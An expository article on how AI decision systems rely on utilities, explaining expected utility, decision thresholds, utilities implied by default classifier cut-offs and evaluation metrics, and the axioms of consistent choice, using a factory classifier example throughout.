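# Utilities set by hand in AI decision systems: whether they can be avoided, and where their first values come from

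## Options, outcomes, probabilities and utilities

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. Its standard rule needs a probability for each thing that may turn out to be true, and a utility, which is a number for how good or bad the result would then be. The rule has long been part of economics and statistics, and engineers use it in AI systems that must act on incomplete information, such as a mail filter that may delete a message, a program that recommends a treatment, or a camera that sorts parts on an assembly line.

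A machine can at least partly work out the probabilities from past cases, but utilities mostly come from people. In *ADA511 0.4*, the notes of a course on data science and AI, Porta Mana and Mæland (2025) briefly state that a designer cannot do without utilities and that only a person's judgement can supply them. These claims make sense only once the parts of a decision problem are clear.

### The parts of a decision problem

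An agent is the person or device that chooses. Its options are the actions it can take, and it takes exactly one. An outcome is whatever turns out to be true that affects how good the chosen option was. Each outcome has a probability, and each pair of an option and an outcome has a utility, a number that is higher when the result is better. Some fields instead use losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed.

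Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?*, tell the story of a factory that makes an electronic component. Some of the components last long and others do not, and the factory puts the two sorts into different devices. A classifier (a program that sorts things into classes) examines each component and gives it label 0 for long-lived or label 1 for short-lived. The two labels are the options, and the two things that may be true of the component are the outcomes. The net gain from one component depends on both:

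| | In truth long-lived (0) | In truth short-lived (1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Label 0** | 15 | −335 |
| **Label 1** | −35 | 165 |

U with two digits stands for an entry of this table, where the first digit is the label and the second is the truth. For example, U01 = −335 is the gain when a component with label 0 is actually short-lived.

A correct label 1 earns the most because short-lived components deliver more power and go into expensive devices. But a short-lived component does extreme damage in a device that needs a long-lived one, and the factory pays for repairs and refunds. A long-lived component in the wrong device also does some damage, but it costs the factory less.

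Money makes the example easy to follow, but utilities can also measure time, energy, health or several such things combined. *Basic decision problems*, an early chapter of the course notes, gives this as a main reason for preferring the neutral word "utility" to "gain". Even when only money matters, the utility of a sum usually differs from the sum itself. Dyrland and colleagues describe the relation as somewhat logarithmic, so each further unit of money adds less utility than the one before. For a firm that handles thousands of components, the effect on a single one is presumably tiny, and the table needs no adjustment.

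Despite its name, an outcome may already be settled when the decision is made. The component is already long-lived or short-lived when the classifier labels it, but the classifier has incomplete information about which. In the chapter *Utilities* (2025), by contrast, a person decides between walking and taking the bus, and may get wet afterwards. Getting wet is more probable on foot, so each option needs its own set of probabilities. In the factory, the label doesn't affect how long a component lasts, so both options use the same set.

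A probability expresses how strongly the agent believes something, given what it knows. *Probability inference*, another chapter of the notes, gives the example of a tossed coin that Alice sees and Bob does not. Alice gives heads a probability of 100%, Bob gives it 50%, and both are reasonable. A frequency, by contrast, is a share that anyone can count. In the factory, the frequency of short-lived components is one half, but the probability that a particular component is short-lived can still be 20% once the classifier has examined its features.

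Probabilities must not be based on utilities, or utilities on probabilities. Judging an event more probable because it would be welcome is wishful thinking. The reverse mistake, judging an outcome more valuable because it is improbable, is less familiar. Dyrland and colleagues mention the "scarcity bias", in which people suppose that recognising a rare class must be worth a lot because the class is rare. Recognising it may be worth a lot, but for reasons other than its rarity.

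### Expected utility

The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. For an option d and outcomes y₁, y₂ and so on:

EU(d) = P(y₁) × U(d, y₁) + P(y₂) × U(d, y₂) + …

The rule is to choose the option with the largest expected utility. Suppose the classifier gives a component a probability of 20% of being short-lived, and so 80% of being long-lived. Then

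EU(label 0) = 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × (−335) = 12 − 67 = −55

EU(label 1) = 0.8 × (−35) + 0.2 × 165 = −28 + 33 = 5

Label 1 is better by 60, so the factory should treat the component as short-lived even though it is four times as likely to be long-lived. Choosing label 0 because it is more likely to be correct would lose 55 per component on average.

Label 1 has the higher expected utility because a wrong label does more harm when the component is short-lived. With a long-lived component, the wrong label lowers utility by 50, from 15 to −35. With a short-lived one, it lowers utility by 500, from 165 to −335. Choosing label 1 over label 0 therefore gives a 20% chance of being 500 better off, which adds 100 to expected utility, and an 80% chance of being 50 worse off, which subtracts 40. The net gain is 60. If the probability of a short life were only 5%, the expected utility would be −2.5 for label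 0 and −25 for label 1, so label 0 would be the better choice. The probability at which the best option changes is called the decision threshold.

*Basic decision problems* gives a simpler example of the same kind, in which an inspector can accept or discard a component. Accepting it has a utility of 1 if it works for a year and −11 if it fails earlier, and discarding it has a utility of 0. If the probability of early failure is 10%, accepting has an expected utility of 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, so the inspector should discard the component even though it has a 90% chance of working for a year. If the probability is 5%, the expected utility is 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.4, so the inspector should accept it.

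There can be more options than outcomes. In *Making decisions*, a company picks one of three advertisements for a user whose income is either at most 50,000 dollars or higher. The first advertisement loses 1 dollar per minute if the user has the lower income and earns 3 if the user has the higher. The second earns 2 in either case, and the third earns 3 with the lower income and loses 1 with the higher. The company's program estimates an 83.3% probability that this user has the lower income, so the expected utilities are −0.332, 2 and 2.332. The third advertisement has the highest expected utility, though not by much over the second, which involves no risk. If options tie for the highest expected utility, the agent can pick any of them. Picking at random limits the damage from small errors in the utilities and makes the agent harder for an opponent to predict.

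### The free zero and unit of utility

Adding 335 to every entry in the factory's table changes the first row to 350 and 0 and the second to 300 and 500. At 20%, the expected utilities are now 280 for label 0 and 340 for label 1, and the difference is still 60. Dyrland and colleagues use these four numbers in a medical version of the example, as the months of life remaining to patients with one of two kinds of tumour after a right or wrong diagnosis. If the probabilities are the same in the clinic as in the factory, the best choice is also the same.

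Dividing the four utilities by 500 gives 0.7 and 0 in the first row and 0.6 and 1 in the second. The expected utilities fall to 0.56 and 0.68, so label 1 still has the higher one.

In general, replacing every utility U by aU + b, where a is positive and b is any number, keeps the options in the same order. Because the probabilities add up to 1, every expected utility changes from EU to a × EU + b. The constant b moves the zero of the scale, and the factor a changes its unit. A negative factor would turn utilities into losses and rank the worst option first. The change must also apply to the whole table. If 100 is added to the first row alone, label 0 overtakes label 1, with an expected utility of 45 against 5.

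The zero and unit of a temperature scale are arbitrary in the same way. A day at 20 °C is not twice as warm as a day at 10 °C, since in Fahrenheit the two readings are 68 and 50. Similarly, a gain of 165 is not eleven times as good as a gain of 15 in any sense that bears on the decision, and a utility of 0 need not mean that nothing was lost. Ratios of differences between utilities stay the same when the scale changes. The wrong label loses ten times as much utility on a short-lived component as on a long-lived one, whether the losses are 500 and 50, as in the original table, or 1 and 0.1, as in the last one.

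Whoever sets the utilities therefore has to supply less than the table suggests. Two of the four numbers only fix the zero and the unit of the scale, and the ten-to-one ratio is enough to choose between the labels at a given probability.

### Initial probabilities and updating

The 20% came from somewhere as well. An initial probability, or prior, is a probability that an agent assigns before it takes the data at hand into account. Bayesian updating replaces it with the probability given those data. The formula is Bayes's theorem, which *Shortcut rules* derives from the basic rules of probability. For a hypothesis H and data D,

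P(H given D) = P(D given H) × P(H) / P(D)

*Conditional probability and learning* (2025) works through an example from a hospital. At first, the agent gives a probability of 18% to the next patient's case being urgent. This includes 4% for "urgent and by helicopter". The agent also gives 1% to "not urgent and by helicopter". When the hospital learns that the patient is coming by helicopter, only these last two possibilities remain, so the probability that the case is urgent rises to 4% out of 5%, or 80%.

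The choice of an initial probability can decide what the agent does. The factory might have a test that 80% of long-lived components pass and only 20% of short-lived ones. Half of all components are short-lived, so the initial probability of a short life is 50%, and for a component that passes the test it drops to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20%. The best label is still 1. In a second factory with the same test and utilities, only one component in ten is short-lived. A component that passes there has a 2.7% probability of a short life and should get label 0, which has an expected utility of about 5.5, against −29.6 for label 1.

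Here the initial probabilities rest on counts of earlier components. But using these counts requires already believing, for instance, that tomorrow's components will resemble yesterday's. *What is an inference?* (2024), from an earlier edition of the course notes, makes the general point that calculating a probability requires other probabilities, which require others in turn, until the chain ends at something the agent takes for granted, typically direct observations. Sometimes everyone accepts these starting points, but when some people do not, the result is only the best available for now.

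### Three claims about utilities

Porta Mana and Mæland admit that utilities can be quite difficult to assess. In *Utilities* they nevertheless hold that whoever decides either relies on a utility, at least implicitly, or makes a decision that is "sub-optimal or logically inconsistent". They add that at some level people must specify utilities which no further analysis yields, and that this is "simply unavoidable – just like the specification of some initial probabilities". That makes three claims:

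1. Every decision uses utilities, at least implicitly.
2. People must put in some utilities that they cannot derive from anything further.
3. In this respect utilities are like initial probabilities.

The first claim depends on the word "implicitly". The utilities in the factory's table are explicit because someone wrote them into the system and the system calculates with them. An implicit utility is one that nobody wrote down, but under which the system's choices would maximise expected utility. The two can be close. In the software that accompanies the course, if a user calls the decision function without a table of utilities, the function fills in 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. The second half of the claim makes it weaker than the slogan that every decision uses utilities. It allows for an agent with no utilities, explicit or implicit, whose choices are then supposed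 to be worse or inconsistent. Supporting this requires a mathematical proof from axioms, which are conditions on what counts as consistent choice, and reasons to accept those axioms.

Such a proof would show that suitable numbers exist for an agent's choices, but it would leave open the second claim, which is about where a designer gets them. Many utilities are derived, meaning they are calculated from other utilities. The −335 in the factory is an average of this kind. According to Dyrland and colleagues, a short-lived component in the wrong device usually causes a breakdown, the customer usually requires a refund when it does, and the amount of the refund may vary. But each refund and repair in that average already has a value. The second claim is that tracing such values back eventually leads to a stipulated utility, one that somebody puts in without calculating it from other utilities.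 To argue for this, one has to examine chains of derivation and address the possibility that a machine learns the values by watching people.

The third claim is a comparison, and it does not follow from the second. Two calculations may both need a starting point but differ in how easily evidence can correct it later. In the hospital example, one piece of news moved a probability from 18% to 80%. Sales records could correct the factory's estimate of its average refund in much the same way. It is harder to see what record would correct the judgement that the table should count refunds and not the trouble to customers with broken devices.

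## How a decision rule reveals the utilities behind it

When there are only two options, a short calculation shows what it means to use a utility implicitly. The calculation derives a decision threshold from utilities, and running it backwards gives the utilities under which a given threshold would be best.

### From utilities to a threshold and back

Let p be the probability that a component is short-lived. Choosing label 1 over label 0 improves the result by U11 − U01 if the component is short-lived and worsens it by U00 − U10 if the component is long-lived. Label 1 therefore has the higher expected utility when

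p × (U11 − U01) > (1 − p) × (U00 − U10)

The two sides are equal at the decision threshold p*, which is

p* = (U00 − U10) / [(U00 − U10) + (U11 − U01)]

In the factory's table the two differences are 50 and 500, so p* is 50/550, or about 9.1%. At that probability both labels have an expected utility of about −16.8. The factory should choose label 1 above that probability and label 0 below it.

The formula makes sense only if the right label is better than the wrong one for both kinds of component. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) calls these two requirements the "reasonableness" conditions. If label 1 were also better for long-lived components, the factory should use it for every component and would need no probabilities.

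To go backwards, write the threshold as odds:

p* / (1 − p*) = (U00 − U10) / (U11 − U01)

A factory that switches labels at a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, chooses as if both errors were equally costly, even if nobody there ever thought so. Its own table puts the costs at 10 to 1, so it picks the worse label for every component with a probability p between 1/11 and 1/2, at an average loss of 550p − 50. For a component at 40%, the average loss is 170.

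A threshold can also be high. *A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers* (Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana, 2022) describes a patient who has a 70% probability of having a condition but should still not be treated, because the only treatment would severely harm someone without the condition. By the formula, withholding treatment is right if the treatment harms a patient without the condition more than 7/3 times as much as it helps a patient with it.

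### What a threshold leaves open

A threshold of 1/11 fixes only the ratio of 10 to 1. A table with 1 and 0 in the first row and 0 and 10 in the second has the same threshold as the factory's. Elkan points out that a two-by-two table has two free numbers once its zero and unit are set, but only one of them affects decisions. The other does not, because adding the same amount to both entries of a column never changes which label is best. If the factory gained an extra 1,000 from every short-lived component, whatever its label, it would have reason to make more of them, but it would label them as before. So we cannot tell from its labels which kind of component it would rather produce.

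Elkan discusses a cost table from a public set of German loan applications. It gives a cost of 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for the other two cases. Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the customer is, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. Measured from what the bank had before, a refusal should count as 0, a default as −5 and a repaid loan as +1. If each of the four cases occurs once, the bank ends up 4 poorer, and if it makes four loans that are all repaid, it ends up 4 richer, a difference of 8. Under the published table, the difference is 6. Yet under both tables the bank should refuse whenever the probability of default is above 1/6, so nobody could discover the mistake by watching its decisions.

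We learn even less from a single choice. If the factory chooses label 1 at 20%, it counts an error on a short-lived component as at least four times as bad as the other error, but the ratio could be anything above that. To find the threshold, we need to see choices on both sides of it.

Inferring the utilities also requires knowing the probabilities. Suppose a program gives each component a score between 0 and 1, and the factory uses label 1 for scores above 0.5. If only one in eleven of the components with a score near 0.5 is short-lived, this cut-off fits the factory's table perfectly, and anyone who took the score for a probability would wrongly conclude that the factory ignores the difference in costs. Scores that differ from the true probabilities are common. Elkan mentions naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features of a case as independent and whose probabilities usually come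 out too close to 0 or 1. An observer who knows neither the probabilities nor the utilities can at best work out their products.

### Treatment thresholds in medicine

Doctors often have to decide on a treatment before they know whether the patient has the disease. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study from rural Burkina Faso, traces the use of thresholds in such cases to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer, who compared the benefit of treatment, B, with its harm, H. B is how much better off treatment leaves a patient who has the disease, and H is how much worse off it leaves a patient who doesn't. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the resulting threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H). This is the factory's formula with treatment in place of label 1, and if the benefit is ten times the harm, the threshold is again 1/11.

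*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of ordering a test first, which creates two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without a test above the upper one, and test in between.

For example, 80% of long-lived components and 20% of short-lived ones pass the factory's test. A pass divides the odds of a short life by four, and a failure multiplies them by four. If the test is free, it can change the best label only when the probability of a short life before testing is between 2.4% and 28.6%. If it costs 5 per component, it is worth using only between 3.7% and 25%. The factory where half of all components are short-lived should therefore skip the test, and the one where a tenth are short-lived should use it.

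Researchers have also inferred thresholds from decisions, for example by giving doctors written cases that differ only in the probability of disease and noting where their answers change. A doctor who starts treating at a 25% probability of disease acts as if the benefit of treatment were three times the harm. *Comparing Aggregate Estimates of Derived Thresholds for Clinical Decisions* (1986) proposes statistical methods for comparing such thresholds between groups of clinicians. Differences in thresholds might explain why some clinicians order more tests than others.

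But this ratio may not reflect how the doctor weighs benefit against harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have made little use of the threshold model because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from those seen in practice. They suggest that people often do not maximise expected utility, that the calculations may leave out what the patient cares about, and that researchers sometimes apply the model to the wrong kind of problem. Whatever the reason, some ratio of benefit to harm will always fit the threshold a doctor uses. That ratio describes the utilities under which the doctor's behaviour would be best, but other evidence is needed to show that the doctor holds them.

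The wrong kind of problem, in their view, is one where the disease is defined by the very event that the treatment should prevent. Their example is a patient who has had a blood clot and may get another. Drugs that thin the blood make a new clot less likely but can cause serious bleeding. Here the risk of a clot could enter the calculation twice, as the probability of disease and again as part of the utilities. To avoid this, Djulbegovic and colleagues take the patient's condition as certain and calculate how high the risk of a new clot must be:

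threshold risk = (weight of a bleed relative to a clot) × (risk of bleeding from the drug) / (share of clots that the drug prevents)

Suppose that 2% of treated patients bleed and that the drug prevents 80% of clots. The threshold is 2.5% for a patient who thinks a bleed is exactly as bad as a clot, and 5% for one who thinks it is twice as bad. Working backwards from 2.5% with the general formula gives a ratio of 39 to 1. The ratio is this high because the drug rarely does harm, not because the patient has an extreme fear of clots. Among 100 patients who would otherwise have a clot, the drug prevents 80 clots and causes 2 bleeds, a net gain of 78. Among 100 who would not, it causes 2 bleeds. The ratio read from a threshold therefore combines values with medical facts, and one has to know the facts to work out the values.

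Official risk thresholds can also imply a ratio of this kind. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, many guidelines call a five-year risk of a new clot high if it is above 30%, intermediate at 15%, and low at 3% or less, but it is unclear how anyone arrived at these numbers. A doctor who uses one of them to decide whether to start or stop treatment relies on utilities that nobody has stated.

### Default cut-offs in software

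Programs that learn to classify often come with a threshold already set. Elkan explains that standard learning methods aim to maximize the share of correct answers, which with two classes amounts to a threshold of 0.5. The widely used software library scikit-learn has 0.5 as the default for classifiers that give probabilities, but its *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this is probably not the best choice for a given task. The library also has a tool that searches for a better threshold once the user has stated the gains and costs.

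The course's decision function uses an identity matrix as its default table of utilities, with 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. This default has the same effect, and *Making decisions* equates it with judging by accuracy. For a component at 20%, the function would return label 0, the worse label for the factory, and nothing would show the user that it had used a table of utilities.

No single cut-off is right when the stakes differ from case to case. Elkan considers a bank that must approve or refuse credit card payments. In his example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth 20 dollars, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs 20 dollars in annoyance to the customer. Approving a payment of x dollars loses all of x if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of x if it is legitimate. The probability of fraud at which the bank should refuse is then

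(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

The cut-off is about 40% for a payment of 10 dollars, 15% for 100 dollars and 4% for 1,000 dollars. A bank that used one cut-off for all payments would be acting as if a large fraud mattered no more than a small one.

Utilities can also be set through the training data. Elkan proves that changing the proportions of the classes in that data can have the same effect as changing the cut-off. To make a cut-off of 0.5 work like one of 1/11, the factory would keep all the short-lived components and only a tenth of the long-lived ones. The odds of a short life in the training data would then be ten times too high, which makes up exactly for leaving the ten-to-one costs out of the cut-off. A developer who balances the classes only because one is rare therefore also changes the implicit utilities, perhaps unintentionally.

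Elkan nevertheless advises against this method for the standard learning programs he examines, because changing the proportions has little effect on how they learn. He recommends training on the data as they are and then calculating each decision from the estimated probabilities and the costs. This also keeps the costs where people can see and change them.

### Losses for numerical estimates

Many programs estimate a number, such as a price or a waiting time. Their options are the possible estimates, and a loss measures how bad it is to be off by a given amount. Different losses lead to different best estimates even when the probabilities are the same.

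Suppose the factory has to estimate the refund for a broken device as a single number. The refund has a 40% chance of being 100, a 25% chance of being 200, and a 35% chance of being 600.

| Loss | Best estimate | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 300 |
| Absolute error | Median | 200 |
| 0 if exactly right, 1 if wrong | Most probable value | 100 |

For squared error, the expected loss of an estimate a is the average of (a − Y)², where Y is the true refund. Its slope is 2 × (a − mean of Y), which is zero at the mean, where the expected loss is lowest. For absolute error, raising the estimate by one unit reduces the error by one if the truth is higher and increases it by one if the truth is lower. Raising the estimate therefore lowers the expected loss as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, so the best estimate is the median. With the last loss, every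 wrong estimate is equally bad, so the best estimate is the value most likely to be exactly right.

These losses are symmetric, so an estimate that is 50 too low incurs the same loss as one that is 50 too high. If the loss per unit were ten times as large for underestimates as for overestimates, the best estimate would be the lowest one with at most a 1/11 probability that the refund is higher, which is 600 in the example. The fraction is the same as in the factory's threshold because both come from a ten-to-one ratio.

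A developer may train a program with squared error because it is mathematically convenient, without believing that an error of 20 is four times as bad as an error of 10. The loss implies a utility only for someone who acts on the estimate as it stands. If the program instead reports the probability of each of the three refunds, the user can apply a different loss.

### Choosing between two classifiers

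The same problem arises one step earlier, when someone has to decide which program to use. Dyrland and colleagues continue the story of the factory with two classifiers, A and B, which the developers have tried out on components whose durability they know. Of every 100 components, 50 are long-lived and 50 short-lived. A gives the right label to 27 of the long-lived ones and 35 of the short-lived ones, and B to 43 and 32. The developers compare them by the usual metrics, which are formulas for scoring a classifier:

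| Metric | What it measures | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of components with the right label | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Precision | Share of components with label 0 that are long-lived | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Recall | Share of long-lived components with the right label | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Specificity | Share of short-lived components with the right label | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.59 | 0.77 |
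| Fowlkes–Mallows index | Geometric mean of precision and recall | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Matthews coefficient | Correlation between label and truth | 0.24 | 0.51 |

B scores higher than A on all the metrics except specificity, and the developers recommend it. The manager has doubts and runs both classifiers on separate production lines. A gains 3.5 per component and B loses 3.5.

The manager could have calculated this in advance by multiplying each utility by the share of components it applies to and adding the results. Out of 100 components, B gets 16 more long-lived ones right, worth 50 each, and A gets 3 more short-lived ones right, worth 500 each, so A is ahead by 1,500 − 800 = 700, or 7 per component. Choosing A for its specificity would have been right here only by luck, because A is better only if an error on a short-lived component is more than about 5.3 times as bad as an error on a long-lived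 one. Dyrland and colleagues give a second table in which errors on short-lived components are still worse, but B averages a utility of 7.3 per component and A only 4.7.

Some of the metrics correspond to a table of utilities. Accuracy corresponds to the identity matrix. Recall corresponds to a table with a 1 for correctly labeled long-lived components and 0 everywhere else, and specificity to a table with a 1 for correctly labeled short-lived components and 0 everywhere else. Each of these metrics ranks all classifiers correctly for a user who has those utilities.

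F1 and the Matthews coefficient do not correspond to any table of utilities. With a table, each additional correct label on a long-lived component adds the same amount to the total, whereas with F1 the amount depends on the classifier's other results. Starting from A's results, one more correct label on a long-lived component raises F1 about 2.4 times as much as one more on a short-lived component, but starting from B's, only about 1.6 times as much. Precision and the Fowlkes–Mallows index have the same defect. Dyrland and colleagues conclude that each of these metrics ranks some pairs of classifiers in the wrong order, whatever the user's utilities.

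They say the same of the area under the curve, a popular score that averages a classifier's performance over many cut-offs, although the user will work with only one. They also say it of balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, because the utilities it implies change with the class proportions. That conclusion is too strong for balanced accuracy. When both classes are equally common, as in the factory, balanced accuracy equals accuracy and is correct for anyone who cares equally about both errors.

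The argument against these metrics also depends on adding up utilities case by case. This works for the factory, where one broken device doesn't make the next one more expensive, but it wouldn't work for a repair shop that can handle only ten failures a day and must turn the eleventh customer away.

### Decision curves

Often the people who compare classifiers cannot agree on a table, or have never drawn one up. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision Curve Analysis*, offered doctors a method that needs only a threshold. For a given threshold p*, they calculate the net benefit of a prediction model:

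net benefit = (share of true positives) − (share of false positives) × p* / (1 − p*)

Among the patients a doctor would treat based on the model, those with the disease are true positives and those without it are false positives. The odds of the threshold convert the harm of unnecessary treatment into the same unit as the benefit of necessary treatment. The decision curve plots the net benefit for a range of thresholds, alongside the curves for treating everybody and treating nobody.

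In the factory, a true positive is a short-lived component with label 1. At the threshold of 1/11, A has a net benefit of 0.35 − 0.23/10 = 0.327 and B has 0.32 − 0.07/10 = 0.313. Multiplying the difference of 0.014 by 500, the value of a correct label on a short-lived component, gives the same 7 per component.

But putting label 1 on every component has a net benefit of 0.5 − 0.5/10 = 0.45, far above both classifiers. In money, it brings in 65 per component, against A's 3.5. Given this comparison, which is missing from the story, the manager should have dropped both classifiers, at least as delivered. If their labels are fixed, A is not the best choice at any threshold. Label 1 for everything is best below about 30%, B is best from there to about 82%, and label 0 for everything is best above that.

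The reason is that label 0 from either classifier is too unreliable for such unequal costs. Of the components that A labels 0, 15 out of 42 (36%) are short-lived, and for B it is 18 out of 61 (30%). Both are well above 1/11. To avoid this problem, Dyrland and colleagues propose in their companion paper to treat a classifier's output like the result of a medical test. They use cases with known answers to calculate the probability of each class given that output, and only then apply the utilities. The user can then change the utilities for each new case without retraining the classifier.

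People don't have to fill in a table to use a decision curve, but someone still has to say which part of the curve applies. A doctor who says that the threshold lies between 5% and 15% is also saying that the benefit of treatment is between about 6 and 19 times the harm.

### How wrong the utilities can be

Defenders of the standard metrics may reply that real utilities are guesses, and that a wrong table could do more damage than a standard metric. Dyrland and colleagues tested this with a simulation. They rescaled all tables so that the lowest entry was 0 and the highest 1, drew a "true" table at random, and added random errors to it. They then drew two classifiers and checked whether the table with errors, or a standard metric, ranked them in the opposite order from the true table.

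The results depend on assumptions about typical problems. One class's share of the cases was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The classifiers were fairly good, with recall and specificity between 0.5 and 1 and a median of 0.85. The true tables were either spread evenly over all tables in which right labels are worth more than wrong ones, or clustered around the identity matrix.

With evenly spread tables, accuracy misranked 8.7% of the pairs, and the other metrics did worse. Utilities whose errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, misranked only 4%. The share of misranked pairs grew roughly in proportion to the size of the errors. Dyrland and colleagues conclude that utilities can be wrong by up to about 20% of the highest utility and still misrank fewer classifiers than F1, the Matthews coefficient and the other metrics that correspond to no table. At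 errors of around 0.25, a table contains hardly any information about the true one, and accuracy ranks classifiers better. This agrees with their proof that someone unsure about the utilities should average over the possible tables, since complete and symmetric uncertainty leads to the identity matrix, which corresponds to accuracy.

They call their answer cursory because nobody has surveyed which utilities and classifiers occur in practice. The simulation also uses a mild kind of error, scattered around the true values. A designer who forgets a whole type of harm, such as trouble to customers, makes errors that all go in one direction.

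Rough utilities that work well on average can also lead to the wrong choice in a particular case. Suppose the factory values the result of a wrongly labelled long-lived component at −85 when it is really −35. This error of 0.1 on the rescaled table is enough to put B ahead of A, with an average of −7 for B and −8 for A. The factory would then choose B and be 7 per component worse off than with A. Still, the simulation is a partial answer to the objection. Rough utilities usually do better than a metric that matches no set of utilities, and a designer can check how much a particular ranking depends on the utilities chosen.

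### Metrics for unknown users

General metrics are easiest to justify when developers don't know their users and so cannot know the utilities. A research group that publishes a classifier may have users with thresholds of 1/11, 1/3 and 0.9. Such a group can sensibly report how good the probabilities are and let each user add their own utilities. But a single score for the quality of probabilities has to weight errors at different thresholds against each other.

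In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) examine which weights over decision problems are implied by common metrics. They call a metric aligned with a family of decision problems if it ranks predictions exactly as the average utility across those problems would, under some fixed set of weights. For decisions with two options, the family contains one problem for each threshold c between 0 and 1, with a penalty of c for acting unnecessarily and 1 − c for failing to act.

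Building on earlier results in statistics, they give the weights for three well-known scores:

- Accuracy puts all its weight on c = 0.5.
- The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the truth (1 or 0), gives every threshold the same weight.
- The negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what turned out to be true, has the weight 1 / [c(1 − c)]. This is about 4 at c = 0.5 and about 101 at c = 0.01, and it grows without limit towards 0 and 1.

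The Brier score shows how this works. If a component is short-lived and the program gave this a probability of f, each user whose threshold c is above f fails to act and loses 1 − c. Doubling these losses and adding them up over all thresholds from f to 1 gives (1 − f)², the Brier score. When f = 0.2, the score is 0.64.

Schneider and colleagues call all three sets of weights "pathological", meaning that the weights sit on a single point, carry no information, or grow without limit at the extremes. The criticism fits accuracy and the log-likelihood better than the Brier score, whose equal weights are defensible for someone who knows nothing about the users. In medicine, for example, a missed disease is usually worse than an unnecessary treatment, so equal weights would be harder to defend.

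Other scores don't match any set of weights. Calibration error measures whether events with a stated probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. It compares groups of predictions, so the effect of changing one prediction depends on the others. Schneider and colleagues prove that no score with this property can be aligned with decisions whose utilities add up case by case. They also consider problems where a user picks the best few items from a long list, as a recommender system does. There, the utility of one prediction does depend on the others, but none of the common metrics they examine is aligned with these problems either.

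Their results for numerical predictions are similar. They consider a program that can either give an estimate, with squared error as its loss, or pass the case to a human, with a fixed loss. The program does best by giving the mean when the variance is at most that fixed loss and passing the case on otherwise. Mean squared error is aligned with this problem only if the loss for passing a case on is infinite, so that the program never does it.

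Schneider and colleagues propose that evaluators choose a family of decisions, assign plausible weights to its members, and use the weighted average utility as the metric. In tests with ten classification and ten regression models, the new metrics agreed best with the utilities of the matching decisions. This is unsurprising, since the metrics were built from the same families used in the tests. A harder test concerned a wind farm that must offer electricity a day ahead and may pay a penalty if it delivers more or less than promised. This test used rank correlation, which is 1 when a metric orders the models exactly as the farm's earnings do and −1 when it reverses the order. The median correlation was −0.16 for the log-likelihood, −0.24 for calibration error, 0.09 for mean squared error and 0.16 for both new metrics. The new metrics did best, but their correlation was weak and ranged from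 below zero to about 0.4 over repeated samples. A farm that knows its prices and penalties would do better to calculate its earnings directly.

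## What the theorems about consistent choice prove

Anyone who labels components by a fixed threshold implicitly acts on some ratio of utilities. But an agent with many options might prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, or have no view about some pairs, and then it is unclear whether any table of utilities fits its choices. In *Utilities*, Porta Mana and Mæland argue that an agent which weighs very different advantages, such as a longer life against a more comfortable one, implicitly sums them up in a single number, because otherwise it would choose irrationally and others could exploit it.

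The argument behind this has five steps:

1. If an agent's preferences violate certain axioms, there are situations in which it ends up with something worse, by its own standards, than it could have had.
2. Rational preferences never have this effect.
3. Rational preferences therefore satisfy the axioms.
4. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.
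5. An agent therefore either has utilities, at least implicitly, or is irrational.

Only step 4 is a mathematical theorem. The rest depends on whether violating an axiom harms the agent, which differs from axiom to axiom.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known version of the theorem in the 1940s. Their agent compares prospects, which are lists of possible results with their probabilities. For example, giving label 0 to a component that has a 20% probability of being short-lived is a prospect with an 80% chance of gaining 15 and a 20% chance of losing 335. The theorem has four axioms, here in the form used by Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*:

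- **Completeness:** Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same probabilities.
- **Continuity:** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

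The proof constructs utilities from the agent's preferences. In the factory's table, the best result is 165 and the worst is −335. The axioms imply that, for each result in between, the manager finds some gamble between the best and worst results equally good. The utility of the result is the probability of the best result in that gamble. If the manager finds 15 for certain as good as a 70% chance of 165 and a 30% chance of −335, the utility of 15 is 0.7.

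Independence then lets us replace each result in a prospect with its matching gamble. For the component at 20%, label 0 becomes a gamble with a 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% chance of the best result and a 44% chance of the worst. Label 1 becomes a gamble with a 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 68% chance of the best result. Both options are now gambles on the same two results, so the manager prefers the one with the larger chance of the better result. That chance is the expected utility. The numbers 0.7, 0, 0.6 and 1 are the values in the factory's original table, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

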